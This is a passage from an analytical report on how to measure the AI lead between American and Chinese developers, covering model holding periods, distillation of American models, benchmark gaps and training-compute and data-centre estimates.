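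Followers probably get some help from released models without depending on them completely. Suppose the follower has eight months of work left when the leader finishes its model, and works 25% faster once that model is public. If the leader holds its model for two months, the follower has six months of work left at release and finishes it in 6 ÷ 1.25 = 4.8 months. The measured lead is 4.8 months, and the true lead, which includes the two months of holding, is 6.8 months. Each extra month the leader holds its model shortens the measured lead by 0.8 months and lengthens the true lead by 0.2 months.

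### How to tell copying from independent work

Plotting the measured lead against the leader's holding period for many models would, in principle, show how much followers learn from the leader's released models. If followers work independently, the measured lead falls by a month for each extra month the leader holds a model. If they copy the released model, the lead stays the same however long the hold. If the release helps them only partly, the lead falls by less than a month for each extra month.

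Outsiders lack the data to estimate this slope well. Suppose holding periods have a standard deviation of one month and everything else that affects the measured lead has a standard deviation of two months. With 16 independent pairs of models, the standard error of the slope would be 2 ÷ (1 × √16) = 0.5, barely small enough to distinguish a slope of −1, which indicates independent followers, from a slope of zero, which indicates copiers. Outsiders also know most recent American holding periods only to within a range of about a week to two months. Random errors in the holding periods flatten the estimated slope, so poor data would make independent followers look like copiers.

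Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes about three months, even for a company that knows exactly how to repeat the leader's work. A follower that matches a whole new model within a few weeks must therefore have done most of the work already. Google, for example, announced PaLM within three weeks of GPT-3.5. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 each lagged by over four months, which is long enough for copying but also consistent with independent work.

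The three-month minimum doesn't apply to improvements made only in post-training. Z.ai used the same base model for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and launched them 62 days apart, so a follower might copy a particular skill in about two months.

The plot also doesn't show help that doesn't depend on a release. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) lists several examples, including researchers who take ideas with them when they change employers and an attacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took information about how it develops its technology. A follower with such a source can start copying as soon as the leader makes a discovery. Its true lag would be d whatever the leader's holding period, and the measured lead would fall by a month for each month of holding, so even a company that learned everything through theft would look independent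 on the plot.

### Evidence that followers use American models

Anthropic's February 2026 report accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's requests used Claude as a judge for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so MiniMax, at least, began copying the model almost as soon as it came out.

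Anthropic concluded that these companies' apparently rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models. Its traffic records are direct evidence that they used Claude, but Anthropic couldn't observe how much their models improved as a result. Anthropic competes with these companies and used the report to argue for export controls, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the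 core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies develop models. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

The dates don't fully support the agencies' account. The agencies link DeepSeek's campaign to the training of V3 and R1, but the models they say it targeted include GPT-5, which came out seven months after R1 and so could only have helped later versions. They also say that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but K3 launched only 37 days after Fable 5, which was offline for part of that time.

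In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late for K3 to learn anything from it, whereas thezvi suspects that K3 learned more from it than from any other Claude model. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last weeks of post-training, but hardly for most of K3's development. Older Claude and GPT models, which the agencies also list, had been available for much longer.

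AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. OpenAI had released o1-preview that September, so the researchers gathered the data in about two months at most. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

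Reuters also reported that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

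Traces in a finished model can reveal which model it learned from, but they don't show how much it gained. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the government found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Some Chinese models also claim to be Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's answers.

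### How much distillation helps

CNAS argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" by distilling if it didn't help them. But thezvi points out that Moonshot would distill even if it helped only a little. An API query is cheap compared with a training run, so heavy querying shows only that the benefit exceeds a fairly small cost.

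Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Under the same assumption, Moonshot's share was 34 to 85 billion, at least five times the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Interconnects says this much data could meaningfully improve post-training, but doesn't consider it a crucial factor or expect its effect on the time gap to be easy to measure. It calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

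Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that the benefit may be limited. Developers mostly use a teacher's answers to get a model started on a new kind of problem. The large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, and training on another model's answers at that stage does harm. Reinforcement learning works only if the model occasionally succeeds at first, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. But DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that a model could learn to reason without first training on example answers, though less efficiently. Beren works at the AI developer Zyphra and says that it also trains on other models' answers, so this view is informed but not neutral.

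Lambert agrees that distillation matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that in some open projects a smaller model has worked better. If so, followers lose less than one might expect when a leader holds back only its newest model.

In experiments, the benefit is large on some tasks and small on others. *The Distillation Game*, a study from May 2026, trained a small Llama model on reasoning written by GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The table gives the Llama model's percentage scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MATH, a harder set.

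| Training of the small model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Reasoning from Gemini | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Reasoning from Claude | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Reasoning from GPT | 54.8 | 14.8 |

*The Distillation Game* (2026) shows that training on the teachers' reasoning as well as questions and answers, rather than on questions and answers alone, raised the student model's scores by about 50 points on the easier problems and by one to five points on the harder ones. The student had only about three billion parameters, so a larger one might have learned more.

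Studies comparing distillation with reinforcement learning also have conflicting results. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites tests by DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral in which distilled models beat models of the same size trained only by reinforcement learning. The distilled models averaged 71.6 against 58.5 in DeepSeek's test, but only 60.7 against 58.9 in Mistral's. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the opposite for models of up to 32 billion parameters, although one reinforcement-learning model in that study did poorly, probably because its training questions were too easy. The results seem to depend on how well the reinforcement learning is done, so a follower that does it well needs a teacher model less.

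Epoch AI weighed a wider range of evidence, which it calls patchy, and guessed that distillation could let a developer reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less.

None of these studies measures how many months a frontier developer gains from distillation. Kimi K3 has almost 90 times as many parameters as the largest student model in the experiments. According to CNAS, a direct measurement would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Toner concludes that public information doesn't show how large the effect is, but that distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers can follow so quickly.

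The timing of Chinese progress doesn't show how much distillation has helped. scaling01 found that Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some time between August and October 2025, soon after the agencies say Moonshot began its campaign. But scaling01 doesn't consider this a good way to date the effect, because catching up may be easier than leading, and developers can train for the skills the index tests. K3 falls on the existing Chinese trend line for the ECI, but this doesn't rule out a large benefit from distillation. If Chinese developers have used distillation for years, the trend line already includes its effect.

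### Did Claude's refusals leave a gap in Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test based on flaws in Chrome, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so training data collected from Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but few attacks. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, so they compared K3 with abilities its developer could not easily have copied.

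If refusals explain the weakness, K3 should also do badly in other subjects that Claude refuses and well in subjects that it doesn't. The evidence mostly contradicts this. K3 was weak on the hardest mathematics, which Claude has no reason to refuse. It beat Opus and GPT-5.5 on GeneBench-Pro, a test of computational biology, although thezvi reports that Fable refused most of the questions. Moonshot might have learned biology from other models, so this evidence weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out.

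A simpler explanation is that K3 struggles with long, difficult reasoning. A security researcher quoted by thezvi says that cyber tests mostly measure reasoning about code, and doubts that a developer could remove cyber skill without harming ordinary coding. Difficulty with long reasoning would also explain K3's weakness in mathematics. CNAS cautions more generally that a company with limited resources may prioritize commercially useful skills, which would produce the same uneven scores as distillation.

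GLM-5.3 scored higher than Fable 5 on CyberGym, which is further evidence against a lasting gap caused by refusals. American filters evidently didn't stop a Chinese developer from improving quickly in cybersecurity.

### Restricted release as an experiment

When a leader announces a model but limits access to a few partners, followers know what is possible but can't train on the model's answers. Claude Mythos Preview looks like a natural experiment in whether followers depend on such access, because the public waited 63 days for an equivalent. Followers should match Mythos Preview about two months later than their past progress suggests if they depend on access, and on schedule if they work independently.

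The effect is too small to identify from one model. scaling01 projects that Moonshot will reach that level on 23 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 7 November to 22 February 2027. Adding 63 days to the central date gives 24 February, just outside the interval. A match in December would be mild evidence for independence and one in late February mild evidence for copying, while a date in between would be very little evidence for either.

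Followers could also learn from another company's model while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 Pro has an ECI score similar to Mythos Preview's. In the copying model, the copying time starts when any company releases a model at that level. Anthropic's restriction could therefore have delayed followers by two months only in skills that GPT-5.5 lacked.

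The public release of Fable 5 didn't fully end the restriction either. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Fable 5's safeguards covered distillation as well as misuse. Followers therefore still had less access to Mythos-level abilities than an ordinary release would have given them.

Developers hold back models with unusually strong or dangerous abilities, and Leicht, in *Cut Off*, expects that fear of distillation may lead to tighter limits on availability. Followers take longer to match a large advance, however the leader releases it. Long holds would then tend to coincide with large true leads, so the measured lead wouldn't fall as the hold grew, and an analyst could mistake this pattern for evidence of copying.

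The closest thing to a result so far comes from Anthropic's exploit tasks, on which GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview scored 6%. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so restricting the skill to a few partners didn't stop Z.ai from coming close in that time. The US agencies say Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which may have helped. Z.ai might also have caught up sooner with full access to Mythos Preview.

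Comparing subjects within one released model would be a better test. If a leader filters cybersecurity but leaves mathematics open, both subjects still have the same release date and the same followers. If the lag then grew over several generations of models in cybersecurity but not in mathematics, that would suggest that access matters.

### Does withholding a model slow followers?

In a position statement on open-weight models, Anthropic argues that distillation can't give China AI equal or superior to America's but can bring it "to within a few months of the US frontier". This is close to the copying model, in which the follower never catches up but matches each released model after a fixed delay. If this is right, a leader can extend its true lead by keeping its best models private, at least until followers' own work takes them further than copying would. Epoch AI also notes that withholding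 models would make it hard for followers to keep up through distillation.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that restricting models such as Mythos and Fable would cause only a temporary setback. It says that independent developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek distil because China lacks companies that pay experts to produce training data, and that demand would soon create such companies. It says developers inside large technology groups, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, need distillation less because they already have data from their other businesses. The US agencies have since accused Alibaba of distillation too, but a company can distil without depending on it.

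In the model's terms, this dispute is about how much later followers would arrive on their own. A country's date depends on its fastest developer, so even if Moonshot relied heavily on Claude, losing access to it would delay China only until Alibaba or another company reached the same level. Followers could also still use older models that remain public, and learn from one another. Once one Chinese developer has built an American model's abilities into its own model and published the weights, others can distil freely from the Chinese model.

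The evidence fits partial dependence better than either extreme. Chinese developers have worked hard to use American models, but most researchers who have studied the practice think it accounts for a modest part of those developers' progress. If access to a new model makes a follower 25% faster, as in the earlier example, a 63-day hold adds about 13 days to the leader's true lead and shortens the measured lead by about 50 days.

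## Training compute as a check on release-based leads

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can hide a finished model more easily than the equipment used to train it. Training takes tens of thousands of chips, buildings to house them and electricity to run them, and outsiders can see much of this before the model comes out. If a follower trains with a tenth of the leader's compute, a claim that the two are level needs an explanation.

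GPT-4.5 shows how early these traces can appear. Epoch AI estimates, partly from satellite images, that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. Training probably ran from May to September 2024, and OpenAI released the model in February 2025. Post-training may have filled some of the five months in between, so OpenAI may not have had a finished model for that whole time. But the chips were probably running about nine months before outsiders could test the model.

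### Two ways to estimate training compute

If a developer publishes a model's weights and says how much data it used, researchers can count the operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the usual formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the ones in use. A model that uses 32 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as Epoch's figure for Kimi K2.5.

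Errors in the inputs to a training compute estimate cause proportional errors in the result. Before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, thezvi estimated that the model used about 50 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, because it activates 16 of its 896 specialised blocks. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which draws on the published configuration, gives 104 billion. Using the first figure would have made an estimate of K3's training compute about half what it should have been.

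For closed models, researchers usually start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed reached in practice, typically 30% to 50% in large training runs. An H100 can perform about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at the precision common in training. If OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 H100s for 90 days at 30% utilisation, it used about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. With 100,000 H100s, 165 days and 50% utilisation, the total would be about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly eight times as much.

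When researchers know too little about the hardware used to train a model, they sometimes estimate its training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know. Epoch AI warns against using such estimates to study how benchmarks relate to compute. They also can't be used to check a benchmark-based lead, because they are derived from the same scores.

### GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5

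Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24, so OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute. The two models were close in ability, with ECI scores of 150.0 and 148.2, and Moonshot released K2.5 5.7 months after GPT-5.

To turn the ratio into time, we need to know how fast frontier training compute grows. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the rate at five times a year since 2020. The conversion is

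months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

which gives 18 months for a ratio of 11.4. At 4.5 times a year, the middle of Epoch AI's earlier range of four to five, it is 19 months. The current rate has a 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year, which gives 16 to 21 months.

The compute figures are much less certain than the growth rate. Epoch gives each model one of three labels, and the table converts each label's margin of error into months at fivefold growth.

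| Epoch's label | 90% range | Equivalent in months |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times higher or lower | ±8 |
| Likely | 10 times | ±17 |
| Speculative | 31 times | ±26 |

K2.5 is labeled "likely" and GPT-5 "speculative". If the two errors are independent, the 90% range for the ratio runs from about 0.2 to 700, which means K2.5 could be anywhere from 13 months ahead to 49 months behind. This probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because each label describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and data. But even half that range would be too wide to check a lead of eight months.

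That growth would take 18 months to cover the difference in compute, and K2.5 came out 5.7 months after GPT-5. K2.5 is therefore about 24 months behind a trend line that passes through GPT-5. This estimate changes a great deal if the line passes through another American model instead.

| American model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of K2.5's compute | ECI | K2.5's compute lag, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
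| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 3.6 | 126.0 | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5.7 | 142.0 | 24 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 86 | 147.4 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 11 | 150.0 | 24 |

By this method, K2.5 was more than three years behind Grok 4, even though it scored slightly higher.

### Why less compute can produce a better model

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022 with 3.6 times as much compute as Moonshot later used for K2.5. Yet K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4, nearly the full gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. So using less compute doesn't necessarily mean a developer is behind in capability.

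The main reason is algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, model designs and data that produce the same ability from less compute. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* accounts for this with "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by efficiency, and assumes that efficiency improves fourfold each year. At that rate, a FLOP yielded about 54 times as much effective compute when K2.5 came out as when GPT-4 did. K2.5's effective compute would then be about 15 times GPT-4's. If efficiency had only tripled each year, it would be 6.5 times GPT-4's.

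Some of these gains come suddenly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the post-training methods behind reasoning models let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustrative example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training would produce as good a model as $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind, at about a ninth of the total cost.

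OpenAI's models stopped following the compute trend with GPT-5, which very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-4.5 had also been a disappointment. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. So a company's model with more compute can be weaker than one with less.

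This also undermines the conversion to months. The fivefold annual growth rate describes the largest training runs, which often don't produce the best models. Training compute grew only about threefold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, over 2.4 years, or 1.6 times a year. At that rate, GPT-5's elevenfold advantage over K2.5 would convert to a lead of five years instead of 18 months.

A researcher could in principle correct each model for its developer's efficiency, but developers seldom publish the information needed. Thezvi reports Moonshot's claim that K3's design and training turn compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's, but outsiders cannot easily check the figure.

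### Most recent models have no compute figure

The comparison also can't be repeated for newer models. Epoch AI's data for May 2026 include at least 21 closed American models released after GPT-5 that have no compute figure: ten from OpenAI, six from Anthropic, four from Google and one from Meta. The Chinese models GLM-5, from Z.ai, and Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot, have no figure either, although their weights are public.

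If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 30 trillion tokens, which is only an assumption, the formula gives a rough estimate of about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, a little less than GPT-4. Doubling the data would still leave K3 below GPT-5. But K3's nearest equals, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, are both among the 21, so we have no American figure to compare it with.

### Compute charts that use release dates

Many compute comparisons also use release dates, so they have the same error they are meant to check. Epoch AI counts a model as a frontier model if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. If a trend is drawn through those models by release date, longer holding periods shift it just as they shift CAISI's trend lines.

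The error can be larger than in a benchmark chart. Most of a model's compute has traditionally gone into pretraining, and a developer releases the model only after post-training and any hold. If p_A and p_B are the times that the leader and the follower spend on post-training, and h_A and h_B are their holding periods as before, then

error in the compute lead = (p_B + h_B) − (p_A + h_A)

Release lags distort benchmark-based leads only by the difference in how long developers hold finished models, because post-training is part of reaching a capability. Differences in post-training time also distort leads measured on a compute chart. A leader that spends three months longer on post-training looks three months slower at scaling up, even if it releases every model on the day it is finished.

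### Chips, power and buildings

Evidence about infrastructure doesn't depend on when a model comes out, so unequal release lags don't distort it. Researchers can count chip sales, look for irregularities in customs records, add up the electricity figures that companies disclose, and photograph data centres from above. They usually express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

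Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks one data centre in Inner Mongolia. Work began in October 2023. In June 2025, a satellite image showed blurred colours on some of the cooling fans, which indicated that they were turning, so Epoch concluded that the first building was operating. By August 2026, three buildings were in use. Epoch estimates the site's power from its cooling equipment, then estimates computing capacity from that power and the type of chip it thinks Huawei installed. Its estimates for August 2026 were 170 megawatts and about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

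The table puts this site beside Epoch's estimates for five American developers and a national total for China.

| Developer, site or country | Date | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | December 2025 | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
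| Meta Superintelligence Labs | December 2025 | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | December 2025 | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |
| China, all users | Not given | 2.7 to 2.8 million | Not given |
| Ulanqab site, possibly ByteDance's | October 2026 | 0.12 million | Not given |
| Huawei's Horinger site | August 2026 | 0.08 million | Not given |

The American figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which doesn't cover Chinese developers. The Ulanqab figure is from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total in two ways. Counting chips, including smuggled ones and those that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers, gives 2.7 million. Estimating the computing that China's AI industry needs gives 2.8 million, though the author admits that the second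 method involves a lot of guesswork.

On these figures, the five American developers together used 6.1 million H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as all of China had. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also shows a large American lead, with 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China.

China's total compute is uncertain partly because smuggled chips go unreported. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Trade records give some idea of the routes. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

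Total data-centre power capacity is a poorer guide to AI compute. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*, the International Energy Agency put data-centre capacity at 52 gigawatts in the United States and 28 in China at the end of 2025. The US figure is less than twice China's, whereas the US has about seven times as much AI compute. The power figures include data centres that do no AI work, and less efficient chips do less computing with the same electricity.

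Infrastructure can give a lead in time without any model's release date. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about 12 times as many as the Ulanqab site. At that rate, Ulanqab is about 25 months behind. But this is a lag in construction, and K2.5's score alone shows that Chinese models are not 25 months behind.

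The chips in a data centre may also not be used for training. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia and use them to answer customers' requests, not for training. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between serving customers and research, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. At 40% utilisation, half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 could have supplied the compute to train another GPT-5 in a little over two days. The size of a released model is therefore a poor guide to how much compute its developer has.

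### Model size and pretraining quality

Some researchers compare the number of parameters instead, since larger models usually take more compute to train. Developers of closed models rarely publish this number, so outsiders estimate it from a model's price and response speed, or rely on rumour.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. scaling01 infers from a remark by the chief executive of the coding company Cursor that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 had about 1.5 trillion, and cites estimates of nearly 3 trillion for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If these figures are right, K3 was as large as the American models then on sale, or larger. scaling01 also reports a rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, and says that OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI are working on models of that size. On this view, Moonshot had caught up with one generation of models just as American companies were finishing the next.

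These sizes are weak evidence. K3 uses less than 4% of its parameters for any one token, and a closed model with the same total might use a much larger share. The rumoured size of Mythos is also doubtful, since thezvi thinks the model could be as small as K3.

Another check is to estimate what pretraining alone achieved. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimate thezvi reports, looked at how well K3 does mathematics in a single pass through the network, without writing out its reasoning. This ability depends less on the reasoning skills that a developer adds in post-training, the stage where distillation probably helps a follower most. Greenblatt put K3's pretraining about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, with some other advantages, and concluded that it was about eight months behind.

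The halfway point between those two releases was late August 2025, nearly 11 months before K3, so the other advantages must account for most of the three-month difference. The estimate is longer than the 4.4 to 5.3 months that scaling01 found for K3's overall ability, which fits thezvi's view that Moonshot was closer in post-training than in pretraining. But it still uses Anthropic's release dates. If Anthropic held its models a month longer before release than Moonshot held K3, the true lag in pretraining was about nine months.

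### Testing a claim of convergence

Compute is more useful for testing whether a claim is plausible, such as the claim that a Chinese developer has caught up by matching the scale of American training. If Huawei used its whole Horinger site for one training run at 40% utilisation, the site could perform about 2.8 × 10^24 operations a day. A run the size of GPT-5's would take 24 days, and one the size of Grok 4's, the largest with a public estimate, would take about six months. A run ten times larger than Grok 4's would take almost five years.

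Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* considers runs much longer than a year unlikely, so Horinger could support the first two claims but not the third. Colossus 2 could finish the largest of these runs in a little over three months. The test isn't conclusive for a whole country, because developers can combine sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, and Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro the same way.

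If the claim is only that the follower's model is equally good, we can use compute to estimate how much more efficient the follower must have been. K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with an eleventh of the compute. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, that explains a factor of about two over the 5.7 months between them. The remaining factor of six would have to come from Moonshot's own methods, distillation and errors in the estimates. Epoch guesses that distillation alone could reduce the compute needed severalfold, so the near-match is believable. A required factor of several hundred would be much harder to accept, but even a large factor doesn't refute a claim by itself, since K2.5 outscored Grok 4 with 86 times less compute.

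New infrastructure can also be a sign that a developer has a stronger model than any it has released. If a company fills a huge new site with chips but releases no larger model for a year, it may be holding a finished model back. It may equally be using the chips to serve more customers or run more experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, yet GPT-5 did not use far more training compute than GPT-4.5, the flagship before it. A site's owner may also not be the company using it, since SpaceXAI rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

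Infrastructure evidence is also too imprecise to show when a developer finished such a model. Satellite images show Horinger's second building still incomplete on 5 March 2026 and operating on 12 May, so its starting date is uncertain by 68 days. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5's training run lasted 90 to 165 days, a range of 75 days. Together, uncertainties of that size could move the end of pretraining by more than four and a half months, and the length of post-training would still be unknown. This evidence would have to measure the holding periods of ordinary American models, which probably last between one week and two months.
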